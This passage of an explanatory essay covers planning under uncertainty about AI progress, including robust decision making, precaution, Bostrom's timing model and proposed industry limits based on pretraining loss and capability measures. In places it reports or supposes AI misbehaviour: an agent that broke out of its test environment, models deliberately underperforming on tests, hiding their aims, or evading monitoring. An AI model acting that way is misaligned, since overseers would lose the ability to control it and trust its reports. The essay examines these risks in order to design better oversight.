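4. Everyone looks for changes that would prevent those failures, compares what the changes cost, and repeats the process with the revised plan.

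*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how a Southern California water agency used the method. In 2005 the Inland Empire Utilities Agency planned to use 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water, but it did not consider climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 cases that ran to 2030. The agency counted a case as a failure if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above its best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 of the 200 cases.

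The high costs came from a combination of three of the six uncertainties. Rainfall had to drop by at least 10%, the amount of rain reaching the aquifers had to drop by at least 3%, and climate change had to affect imported water more than expected. If any one of these did not happen, the plan should do reasonably well.

RAND then tried a version that kept the same early investments but had the agency compare projected supply and demand every five years and act if the gap grew too large. Failures fell from about 120 to about 30. The agency adopted this version and also expanded recycling and the storage of surplus water early, which reduced failures to 25. It could have eliminated almost all of them by making every proposed improvement at once, but that was the hardest option to carry out.

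Most of the gain came from a commitment to check and respond, so it depends on future managers keeping that commitment. The 200 cases may not be equally likely, so a drop from 120 failures to 25 doesn't mean the chance of failure fell from 60% to 12.5%.

Robust decision making can also show which assumption a dispute depends on. After the attacks of September 2001, the US government agreed to cover part of insurers' losses from very large terrorist attacks. When Congress debated renewing the programme in 2007, its budget office and the Treasury estimated that it would cost taxpayers money. RAND varied 17 uncertain quantities and found that the two that mattered most were the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and the amount a future Congress would pay to uninsured victims. The budget office and the Treasury had assumed that Congress would pay these victims nothing.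 In RAND's analysis, the programme saved taxpayers money at almost any other level of compensation, and Congress renewed it.

The ministry can ask the same question about its own table. "Assume slow" and "proceed in stages" both lose 2 in a slow rise, so the choice between them doesn't depend on how likely a slow rise is. "Proceed in stages" is better if a fast rise is more than a quarter as likely as a plateau. Officials can debate that ratio without agreeing on a full forecast.

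The method has two serious limits when applied to AI. First, nobody has tested a model of takeoff, whereas the water agency's model was built on well-understood hydrology. Running the growth equation a thousand times with different exponents explores only the futures the equation can produce. Second, a review every five years, which may suit an aquifer, is far too slow for a technology whose capabilities can double within months.

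### When it pays to wait

Option value is what a planner gains by keeping a choice open until more is known. Suppose the ministry gives a plateau 50%, a slow rise 30% and a fast rise 20%. Its best plan is then "proceed in stages", with an expected loss of 2.3. If a perfect study could reveal the future before the ministry had to choose, it would pick the best plan each time:

0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.4

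The study would therefore be worth up to 0.9 billion dollars, but real studies make mistakes. If one correctly warned of a fast rise 80% of the time and gave a false alarm 10% of the time, the expected loss would be 1.9 billion dollars, so the study would be worth only 0.4 billion.

These figures assume that preparing after the study works as well as preparing now. If preparing late for a fast rise lost 8 instead of 4, even the perfect study would be worth only 0.1. If the study arrived too late for the ministry to prepare at all, the loss would be 10, and waiting for it would be worse than proceeding in stages now.

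Some actions also close off choices much more than others. A company that keeps a model's weights private can still publish them next month, but it can't take back the copies once they are out. That is a reason to delay publication when useful evidence is coming soon. Inaction can be just as hard to reverse, because a government that waits too long to negotiate a treaty may find that ten more countries can build the technology.

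*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) models a developer that has a system ready to launch but doesn't know whether the chance of catastrophe is 1%, 99% or somewhere in between. Safety work gradually lowers the risk. Each time the risk has fallen by a fifth, the developer runs a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to the current risk. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, rather than fix a date in advance. Such tests can identify very dangerous systems but can't reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% one. They are also useless if the developer intends to launch regardless of the results.

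### Precaution

Disputes over AI policy are often about the losses in the table as well as the probabilities. Suppose a fast rise would do ten times as much damage to an unprepared country as in the table, so that "assume slow" loses 100 and "proceed in stages" loses 60. "Prepare for fast" then has the lowest expected loss even if a fast rise is only 5% likely.

Supporters of precaution think the damage could be far greater than that. People can't learn from a mistake that kills everyone or permanently takes away their control. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want a global ban on advanced AI and on research into better AI algorithms. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a 2026 scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, is less extreme. As *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarises it, the United States and China agree to a verified ban on runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence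 arrives in 2040 after a decade in which the whole process stays reversible. Life still changes quickly in this scenario, with only 8% of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s. Such a slowdown is meant to give governments time to deal with loss of control, concentrated power and mass unemployment, Axios' *First look* (2026) reports. Milder proposals from 2026 to pace AI development have a similar aim.

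The best argument against precaution is that slowing down can also cause harm that is hard to undo. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. If it came too early, people might conclude that it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it mattered. Development could move to less careful countries or into secret military projects. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI capabilities would jump suddenly when the pause ended. Worldwide enforcement might become oppressive, or a temporary ban might become permanent.

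A planner can't avoid every action that might be irreversible, because pausing and launching both carry that risk. Pausing still has an advantage when it is easier to undo than launching. That is plausible for a verified pause of a few months between two governments that both want to resume, but much less so for a worldwide ban with no end date, whose supporters need to explain who could end it and on what evidence.

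### Resilience

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to develop like earlier technologies, and they prefer resilience, or preparing society to absorb shocks and limit the damage. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they reject policies based on estimated probabilities of catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, but no comparable record exists for AI catastrophes, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

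Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues harmful goals, a speculative risk because the true risk may be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor think research could similarly show whether the assumptions behind misalignment scenarios hold for real systems.

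Meanwhile, they recommend "no regret" policies that would help however AI develops, such as early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government and better defences against cyberattacks. If such a policy is cheap enough, it reduces the ministry's losses in every column of the table, so people can support it without agreeing on a forecast.

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose nonproliferation, meaning measures that limit who can build powerful AI. They argue that the knowledge is already widespread and that falling costs make limits ever harder to enforce. If people depended on only a few models, one flaw could affect everyone, as when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They would rather encourage competition and openly published models, though they concede that this might make a superintelligence harder to control.

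That concession also affects "proceed in stages". Its losses of 1, 2 and 6 rest on the assumption that a ministry can combine measures for slow and fast progress without one undermining the other. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this is often impossible because spreading AI widely helps in one case and concentrating control helps in the other. Their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) explains why it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and that of *AI 2027*.

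Resilience works only if society survives the first shock and has time to respond. A fast rise in AI capability might allow neither. *AI is not normal technology* objects that gradual effects would not show that AI resembles past technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that companies test systems on minor tasks before trusting them with important ones, so they would notice a dangerous system early. They also expect AI tools to help people catch a system that hides its aims during the tests. They may be right, but this is itself a forecast about whether detection will improve faster than concealment.

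This objection does not rule out the no-regret policies, because they are useful during a fast rise in AI capabilities even if they are not enough. The case for openly published models is weaker. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to be ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect, but nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have already copied.

### Preparing early

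In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue for starting work now on problems that superintelligence might bring. They think AI could produce a century of technological progress in a few years, forcing people to make important, hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession. These might concern new weapons of mass destruction, dictators who use AI to hold power, rights to resources in space, or digital minds that deserve moral consideration.

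*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* forecasts a century's progress in about a decade once AI can meaningfully replace human researchers, even if developers stop adding computing power and algorithms improve more slowly, according to its accompanying summary. This forecast doesn't rely on AI improving itself, so preparation could be useful even if the exponent r is below 1. Preparation would matter much less if AI reached a plateau before it could do researchers' work.

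A sceptic could accept all this and still prefer to wait. Future AI systems may be much better at drafting treaties or designing institutions, and planners today may prepare for the wrong problems. For example, a committee might spend 2027 writing rules for asteroid mining that a later AI could improve on within hours.

MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that people can't leave all of these decisions to future AI. Some may arise before trustworthy AI advice exists, and others may determine who controls the AI that gives it. For example, a parliament can more easily limit who may command an automated army before the government has one. A planner could therefore sort problems by deadline. Problems that must be settled before people have trustworthy AI help need work now, while rules for asteroid mining can probably wait.

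### The cost of delay

Bostrom's starting point is that about 170,000 people die every day. In reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he says one could equally claim that everyone dies if nobody builds it. He compares building superintelligence to having risky surgery for a fatal disease.

In his simplest model, people alive today have an average of 40 years left. A successful superintelligence would cut the risk of death at every age to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that it kills everyone at launch, launching increases average life expectancy when:

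(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%, but the threshold depends heavily on how many years of life superintelligence would add. If it extended the average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the threshold would fall to 33%.

People can also launch later, after more safety work. Bostrom assumes that the risk starts at p₀ and declines exponentially at rate r (here a rate of safety progress, unrelated to the growth exponent). The delay that gives people alive today the most expected years of life is:

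t = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence, 1/40, and m₁ is the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch immediately. For an initial risk of 20%, the formula gives:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay | Chance of killing everyone at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 20% |
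| 10% | 8 months | 18.6% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.0% |

Bostrom's recommended delay is longest when safety improves at a moderate rate, because waiting achieves little if progress is slow, and the work is soon done if progress is very fast. He also expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then study the system itself. He therefore recommends moving quickly until then and pausing briefly before full deployment, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The plan relies on developers being willing to pause when competitors are closest and the temptation to launch is strongest.

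In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that the calculation leaves out future generations. Bostrom acknowledges that he considers only people alive now and leaves the wider question for later. In earlier work, he found that if future people also count, very long delays can in theory be best, provided they lower the risk of extinction.

Haggstrom also doubts that people alive today want what the model assumes. He thinks most people would refuse even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He argues that nobody should take such a risk without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, a subject that Bostrom doesn't discuss. The model's arithmetic would also justify killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, since 3% of 1,400 is 42, which is more than 40. It treats this the same as a risk shared by everyone,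 and so leaves out something that most people care about.

One defence in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is that the interests of existing people may be one part of a more complex ethics, and that it helps to study one part at a time. On that reading, Bostrom has identified a real drawback of precaution that its supporters should take into account. He has not shown that a 20% or 90% risk would be acceptable overall, and he says the analysis does not support any particular policy.

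### Whether anyone can call a plan better

All these positions assume that people can tell which plan is better. The philosopher Hilary Greaves has questioned this assumption with the idea of cluelessness, which means not knowing whether an action's total consequences are good or bad. In simple cases, this ignorance matters little. A walker's choice of street might change history through a chance meeting, but the walker has no more reason to expect good results from one street than from another.

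Complex cluelessness arises when there are reasons on both sides of a choice and no clear way to weigh them. Funding AI safety research might prevent a disaster, but it might also speed up the race to build superintelligence by making AI more reliable and so more profitable. Nobody can assume that these effects cancel out.

DiGiovanni extends the problem to effects that nobody has thought of. *Why existing approaches to cause prioritization are not robust to unawareness* gives the steps:

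1. People can't calculate an ordinary expected value when they don't know all the possible outcomes.
2. Following intuition isn't reliably better than chance, because the evidence about the largest effects is very weak. New considerations have also often turned an apparently good action into a bad one.
3. People should therefore use ranges of expected value that allow for unknown outcomes. These ranges are so wide that they don't favour either action.

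Suppose the known consequences make "proceed in stages" better than "assume slow" by 2, but the unknown consequences could change the difference by up to 5 either way. The total difference then lies between −3 and +7, so the ministry can't tell which plan is better. If the unknown consequences could change the difference by at most 1 either way, the total would lie between 1 and 3, and "proceed in stages" would be better.

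Robust decision making still has this problem, because analysts can test a plan only in futures they can describe. A plan that does well in 200 known cases might do badly in a case that nobody included. So if DiGiovanni's challenge succeeds, people who care about all consequences can't say that a robust plan is better than a fragile one, let alone that it's the best one.

A commenter on *Cluelessness*, a summary of DiGiovanni's argument, holds that everyone should have exact probabilities instead of ranges. Each plan would then always have a definite expected value. But two people with the same evidence could choose slightly different probabilities and reach opposite conclusions. Both could act, though neither would have a good argument against the other.

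People might have good reasons to support a policy without knowing all its effects, just as a chess player can have a good reason to protect the king without knowing what a perfect player would do. But the comparison is weak, because players know from the results of millions of games that protecting the king is usually wise, and nobody has a similar record of how policies affect the world over thousands of years.

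*Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare* recommends starting from the reasons for and against a particular action rather than from its effect on global welfare. This is closer to how people make most decisions. The approach doesn't refute DiGiovanni, because someone who considers only the known reasons no longer tries to weigh every consequence equally.

Most planners can reasonably give that up. *Cluelessness* limits its conclusion to impartial altruism and other very far-reaching values, and leaves other values and moral rules in place. A ministry, much like the hospital that only has to keep its computers running, has duties to particular people over particular periods. It can defend "proceed in stages" as the better way to meet those duties, but it has much weaker grounds for claiming that the plan is better for everyone who will ever live.

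## Setting limits and triggers in advance

Under "proceed in stages", the ministry adds the rest of its protections if AI progress speeds up. It must decide now what would count as speeding up, because people will argue about that most when there is little time to decide. A trigger is an observation, chosen in advance, that commits a planner to a stated action.

AI companies already use something similar. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes safety frameworks in which developers name in advance the capabilities that would affect how they develop or release a model. For example, to test whether a model could help with a biological attack, they can ask novices to work through a simulation of the main steps, with and without the model, and compare how often they succeed. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, notes that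 commitments like these are compatible with a range of beliefs about AI progress, because developers have to act only if a model reaches the threshold. Someone who puts the chance of a fast takeoff at 2% could sign the same commitment as someone who puts it at 20%, since the more sceptical person doesn't expect it to take effect.

### What a trigger needs

Suppose the ministry believes that essential services will be in danger once AI can complete projects that take an expert four weeks, or 160 working hours. Its trigger needs five things:

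- a measure, such as METR's time horizon
- a threshold on that measure
- an action that officials can start without another debate, such as spending money already set aside for emergency teams
- someone who has the authority to act and can see the result
- enough lead time for the action to work before the danger arrives.

Lead time is easy to underestimate. Suppose the ministry tests the leading systems every six months, takes a month to confirm a result, and needs three more months to get its safeguards working. If a system crosses the threshold the day after a test, ten months pass before the country has any protection. Testing every month would cut the delay to five months.

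| Doubling time of capability | Growth in ten months | Growth in five months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.8-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 3 months | 10-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 1 month | 1,024-fold | 32-fold |

The ministry could allow for this growth by lowering the threshold. With a doubling time of three months and a delay of ten months, it should act at 16 hours, a tenth of the dangerous level. According to METR's measurements from November 2026, the best models can already do tasks that take people about a working week, so this trigger should have gone off some time ago.

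A lower threshold means spending too early if progress turns out to be slow. With a doubling time of 12 months, AI would take 40 months to get from 16 hours to 160, so the ministry would have paid for its safeguards two and a half years too early and given up the option value of waiting. The margin is also too small if progress keeps accelerating. If the doubling time fell to two months, capability would grow 32-fold during the delay, rather than the tenfold the ministry had allowed for.

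The delay matters much less if development stops while people decide. If a developer may not start its next training run until an evaluator has approved the last one, a slow decision delays development but doesn't make it less safe. The ministry can't impose such a rule on a company in another country, but developers and the governments that regulate them can adopt one. Several of the proposals they made in late 2026 are rules of this kind.

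### Pretraining loss as a yardstick

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 22 November 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes that developers measure progress by pretraining loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The score is taken after the model has learned to predict text but before the later training that makes it a useful assistant.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester shows the model the first three words and records the probability it gave to "chocolate". After doing this for every token, the tester takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results. If a model gives the right answer probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80% on three tokens, its loss is:

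(0.693 + 1.386 + 0.223) / 3 ≈ 0.77

Perplexity is e raised to that number, here about 2.15. Working backwards from a loss gives the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that the model gave to the right token. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures:

| Loss | What OpenAI associates with it | Typical probability of the right token |
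|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | 37% |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | 40% |
| About 0.76 | A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 47% |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Further transformative capabilities, by OpenAI's forecast | About 50% |

An early chatbot and a system that solves open problems in mathematics differ by ten percentage points of accuracy. The scale is hard to interpret because small differences in loss can correspond to large differences in capability.

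Pachocki supports the measure by arguing that most techniques in modern AI only harness an intelligence that comes from the simpler process of training a compressor on a very large body of data. Prediction and compression are equivalent because a program that predicts which tokens are likely can give them short codes. A model with a loss of 0.76 could store the same text in 23% less space than one with a loss of 0.99.

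Loss still measures progress above the human level, and it has two other advantages for a planner. A model at this stage probably can't hide its abilities by deliberately doing badly, which is a growing worry with tests of finished systems. A limit on loss also stays effective longer than a limit on computing power, because it accounts for gains in training efficiency. If efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, a developer that stays under a fixed limit on computation can, after a year, train a model that would have needed over six times as much computation at the start.

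### Pachocki's common limits

Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" and to promise not to cross them. According to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026), the promise would hold until developers can explain how their models behave and have a more reliable way to monitor them than reading their written reasoning. Developers would also agree on common tests and check each other's safety claims. Pachocki doesn't say what the first limit should be or when it should apply.

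Choosing that limit would be difficult, because it requires knowing what a model can do at each level of loss. Yudkowsky, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), says that nobody on Earth predicted which capabilities would appear where on the scale. OpenAI learned by training the model that a loss of about 0.76 goes with new mathematics. No such observation supports the forecast for 0.68 to 0.70. A developer could set the limit at 0.70 and find that the dangerous ability had already appeared at 0.73.

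Loss figures are also hard to compare between companies. Models divide text into tokens differently, which changes the average loss per token, and each company uses its own code as test data. Setting a common limit would require a shared test set that no company had trained on, held by someone they all trusted. Until that exists, the figures are still useful for comparing a company's models with its earlier ones.

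### The acceleration of 2026

OpenAI published losses for 13 models, measured on code from its own codebase. Two days later, METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that other ways of fitting the trend give a speedup of four to ten times.

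A break like this could cause a trigger that had seemed well designed to fail. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 takes about 2.7 years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one, so a committee that reviewed the limit once a year could miss the whole drop.

The factor of seven probably overstates how unusual 2026 was. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was about 0.08, roughly the total change for the whole period before the break at 0.022 a year. Mowshowitz notes that there was then little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The new rate therefore looks so high partly because the old one averages an early drop with a long flat stretch. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly. One reason METR gives is that it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

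There are several candidate explanations for the break, and they predict different things:

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| OpenAI caught up after two years of stalled pretraining | Loss falls in one large step, then more slowly |
| AI is speeding up pretraining research | The fast decline continues or steepens, even for a fixed amount of computation |
| Newer models train on more code | Loss on other kinds of text falls much less |
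| The test set is too small or the method changed | The break shrinks on a larger test set |

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for the first. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model of about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once, and OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years before that. Once it solved the problem, it could apply the accumulated research and its unused computing power together. gw doesn't claim that this is definitely true, only that it is the explanation to beat. It fits the timing well, though it wouldn't rule out a contribution from AI.

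Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes from the measurement, and OpenAI admits that it had little held-out data. The worry about code looks less serious, though the evidence comes from other companies' models. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured open-weight models, which anyone can download, on web text, code and miscellaneous data, and the choice of data made little difference to the results.

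OpenAI could narrow down the possible explanations by publishing the same models' losses on other text and the computation used to train each one. Raschka asks for a chart showing the training computation. If loss at a fixed amount of computation kept falling quickly for another year, the catch-up explanation would become much less likely.

Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's index shows a break at the same time, which adds to the puzzle. Techkoll reports that METR staff, in a research note of 5 December, suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long run of output, such as many pages of reasoning. Progress in that skill can raise test scores while loss hardly changes, and OpenAI's models have differed over time in how much they relied on this skill and how much on lower loss. METR describes this as a possible explanation, and the note had less review than its reports.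 A trigger set on OpenAI's rate of progress in loss would have gone off in 2026, while one set on a break in either index would not.

### Altman and Brockman's limits relative to people

On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, argued in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity as the measure and call it their "closest approximation of model IQ".

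Perplexity isn't well suited to a limit defined relative to people, because it has no natural human baseline. How well a programmer guesses the next token of OpenAI's code would show very little about what they can build. A developer could say that one model has lower perplexity than another, but not that it is twice as far above people as the other.

Letting the limit rise with human abilities creates another difficulty if people are counted together with their AI assistants, because each new model then raises the human level and with it the limit on the next model. A fixed comparison date, like the one Genewein and colleagues use to define superintelligence, would prevent this, but the limit could then loosen only if safeguards improved.

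Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh on the safeguard requirement, which could stop a developer completely if nobody can monitor its models. But the proposal is unfinished as a trigger, because Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

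By OpenAI's account, which Constantin reports, an AI agent broke out of its test environment in September, and the company suspended the training and testing of its strongest models "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI itself chose the trigger, judged whether it had been met and decided when to resume. A company that expects its rivals to continue has a reason to judge the next incident less strictly. Altman and Brockman give this argument for shared rules.

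### Kaplan's reply

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's reply of 4 December, includes the company's own loss curve. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it to set a limit.

The most important is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, lists scores on Anthropic's capability index:

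| Model | Loss | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss set at 0.89 would have allowed o3 and blocked GPT-4.5, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with three versions of Claude Sonnet at almost equal loss scoring 130, 133 and 140. Ivanov gives Epoch's trend for the best models as 16.6 points a year. If the two indices have roughly the same scale, the 15.5-point gap between GPT-4o and o1 amounts to about 11 months of progress that a limit on loss would have missed.

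Developers could also game the measure. A limit on loss forbids models that predict text too well, so a company under pressure would want its model to look worse than it is, which is usually much easier than making it look better. Kaplan's examples are changes to how a company arranges training and to the format of the test. Ivanov's extreme example is a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite on any text containing a Z, yet it could be arbitrarily capable. An outside evaluator could catch crude tricks by briefly training the model on text like the test set before measuring its loss, but subtler tricks might go undetected.

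Kaplan also worries that a cap would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous because it rewards results, and a model may learn to get them in ways its trainers didn't intend. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports another point from Anthropic, that companies could spend the time under a cap finding better ways to train. Progress might then jump as soon as the cap was loosened.

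Ivanov estimated how much a cap might slow progress. Among 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, the Epoch index rose by 6.9 points a year at a fixed loss, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. The first rate is 52% of the second (95% interval: 35% to 75%). If the same ratio holds for the leading companies, a 20-point gain would take almost three years under a cap instead of a year and a half. A cap probably couldn't slow progress much more than this, because the companies in the sample were free to improve their pretraining, and under a cap they would put more effort into other kinds of improvement. Halving the pace would still be valuable if people used the extra time well.

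Kaplan would instead track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* overlaps with this list, reporting how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. These measures are closer to what planners fear than the average probability of a token is. But they are harder to define, and each company has some freedom to decide what counts as research "performed by AI". Anthropic also offers to share data with OpenAI and to support outside evaluators.

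A set of measures needs a rule for combining them. Suppose each of three gives a false alarm in 10% of reviews and detects a real danger 80% of the time, independently of the others:

| Act when | False alarms | Real dangers detected |
|---|---|---|
| Any one measure crosses its threshold | 27% | 99% |
| At least two do | 3% | 90% |
| All three do | 0.1% | 51% |

The appeal of a two-out-of-three rule depends on the three measures being independent, which is doubtful. A model that is good at evading monitoring might also deliberately do badly on tests of its other abilities, and all three measures could then miss the danger. Loss would be a useful addition because it comes from the model at an earlier stage. Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than the exchange suggests, because Pachocki also wants "other measurements" and Kaplan published the loss curve.

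### Amodei's wait, and limits on computing power

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a rule that relies much less on scores. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. It also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

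The wait acts directly on generation time, the length of one round of AI improving AI. Suppose that the wait is 90 days and that work on the next model stops in the meantime:

| Time to build a generation | Generations a year without the wait | With the wait |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 4 | 2 |
| 30 days | 12 | 3 |
| 7 days | 52 | 3.8 |
| 1 day | 365 | 4 |

The rule has its largest effect when AI is improving fastest, which is when tests are most likely to fall behind. It would also rule out singular growth, because Ord's proof requires infinitely many rounds to finish before some date, and they can't if each takes at least 60 days. In practice, developers could keep working with the previous model during the wait, so the numbers would be somewhat higher.

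The rule doesn't limit how much better each generation can be. Four generations in a year, each ten times as capable as the last, would still make AI 10,000 times as capable. The rule also needs to define "much stronger". A company that built ten models, each 7% better than the last, would nearly double capability without building one much stronger than its predecessor. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that completed the wait. A wait of 60 to 90 days helps only if evaluators can learn something important in that time. If they find a problem on day 85, someone needs the power to extend the wait.

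Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would restrict the computing power that companies use to improve AI. Companies should not be able to evade the definition of such work by relabeling their projects, and experts should mostly agree on how to apply it. They would therefore rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss real capability research. Counting everything a company does would be simplest, but would leave no separate allowance for safety research.

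A budget for computing power avoids the question of what a loss of 0.70 means, but it becomes less effective as better algorithms get more out of the same chips. If efficiency went on doubling every 4.5 months, a company could make up for a halved budget in that time. Efficiency would probably improve more slowly than that, because less computing power would also mean fewer experiments, but nobody has measured how much more slowly.

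### If the link between score and capability changes

Every limit relies on a relationship observed in past systems. Above the human level, that relationship could change without anyone noticing. Some of the code in OpenAI's test set must be unpredictable, such as arbitrary names that programmers chose, so loss has a floor above zero. Near that floor, a large gain in ability might lower loss by less than the measurement error. New training methods could also break the link between loss and ability again, as reinforcement learning did.

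| Proposal | What has to stay true | If it stops being true |
|---|---|---|
| Pachocki's limit on loss | Models with equal loss are about equally dangerous | A company can obey the limit while its models become far more capable |
| Altman and Brockman's thresholds | People can tell when they are no longer able to monitor a model | A model that hides its behaviour passes |
| Kaplan's set of measures | At least one measure still responds | The measures disagree, which is a warning, unless all of them fail at once |
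| Amodei's wait | Each generation brings a limited gain, and evaluators can recognise a much stronger model | A single generation goes too far |
| Westover and Sheffield's budget | Progress needs a lot of computing power | Cheaper methods make the budget too generous |

The limit on loss has the most worrying failure, because the score would keep showing that the company was complying. This has already happened once, between GPT-4o and o3, with systems well within the range that people could test. Amodei's wait does best here because it keeps its effect on the number of generations even if every scale becomes unreliable, provided that regulators treat a model they can't place as much stronger. However, the wait doesn't give any warning, which a set of measures might.

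The two would therefore work better together. The wait would apply to every new generation, and the measures would be used to decide whether to extend it. Someone outside the company has to see the results. When METR assessed AI research at Anthropic, it accepted the company's right to redact the assessment but kept the right to disclose whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. An evaluator could use a similar arrangement for a trigger by publishing only whether a model had crossed the threshold, which would reveal much less to competitors than a loss curve would.

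Unsolved problems would be a useful additional measure. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* mentions the open problems in FrontierMath and a project called First Proof. Failing to solve them doesn't set an upper bound on an AI's abilities, so a low score shouldn't be grounds for cancelling a wait.

A threshold should also come with a prediction that can show when the threshold is out of date. Developers could state what index score they expect at each level of loss, and treat any model that scores more than 10 points above the prediction as if it had crossed the limit. With GPT-4o's 127 as the prediction for a loss of about 0.90, both o1 and o3 would have triggered a review. The review of o1 would have delayed a useful product that caused no catastrophe, but it would also have shown, about two years before Kaplan's reply, that loss left out much of what made models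 more capable.
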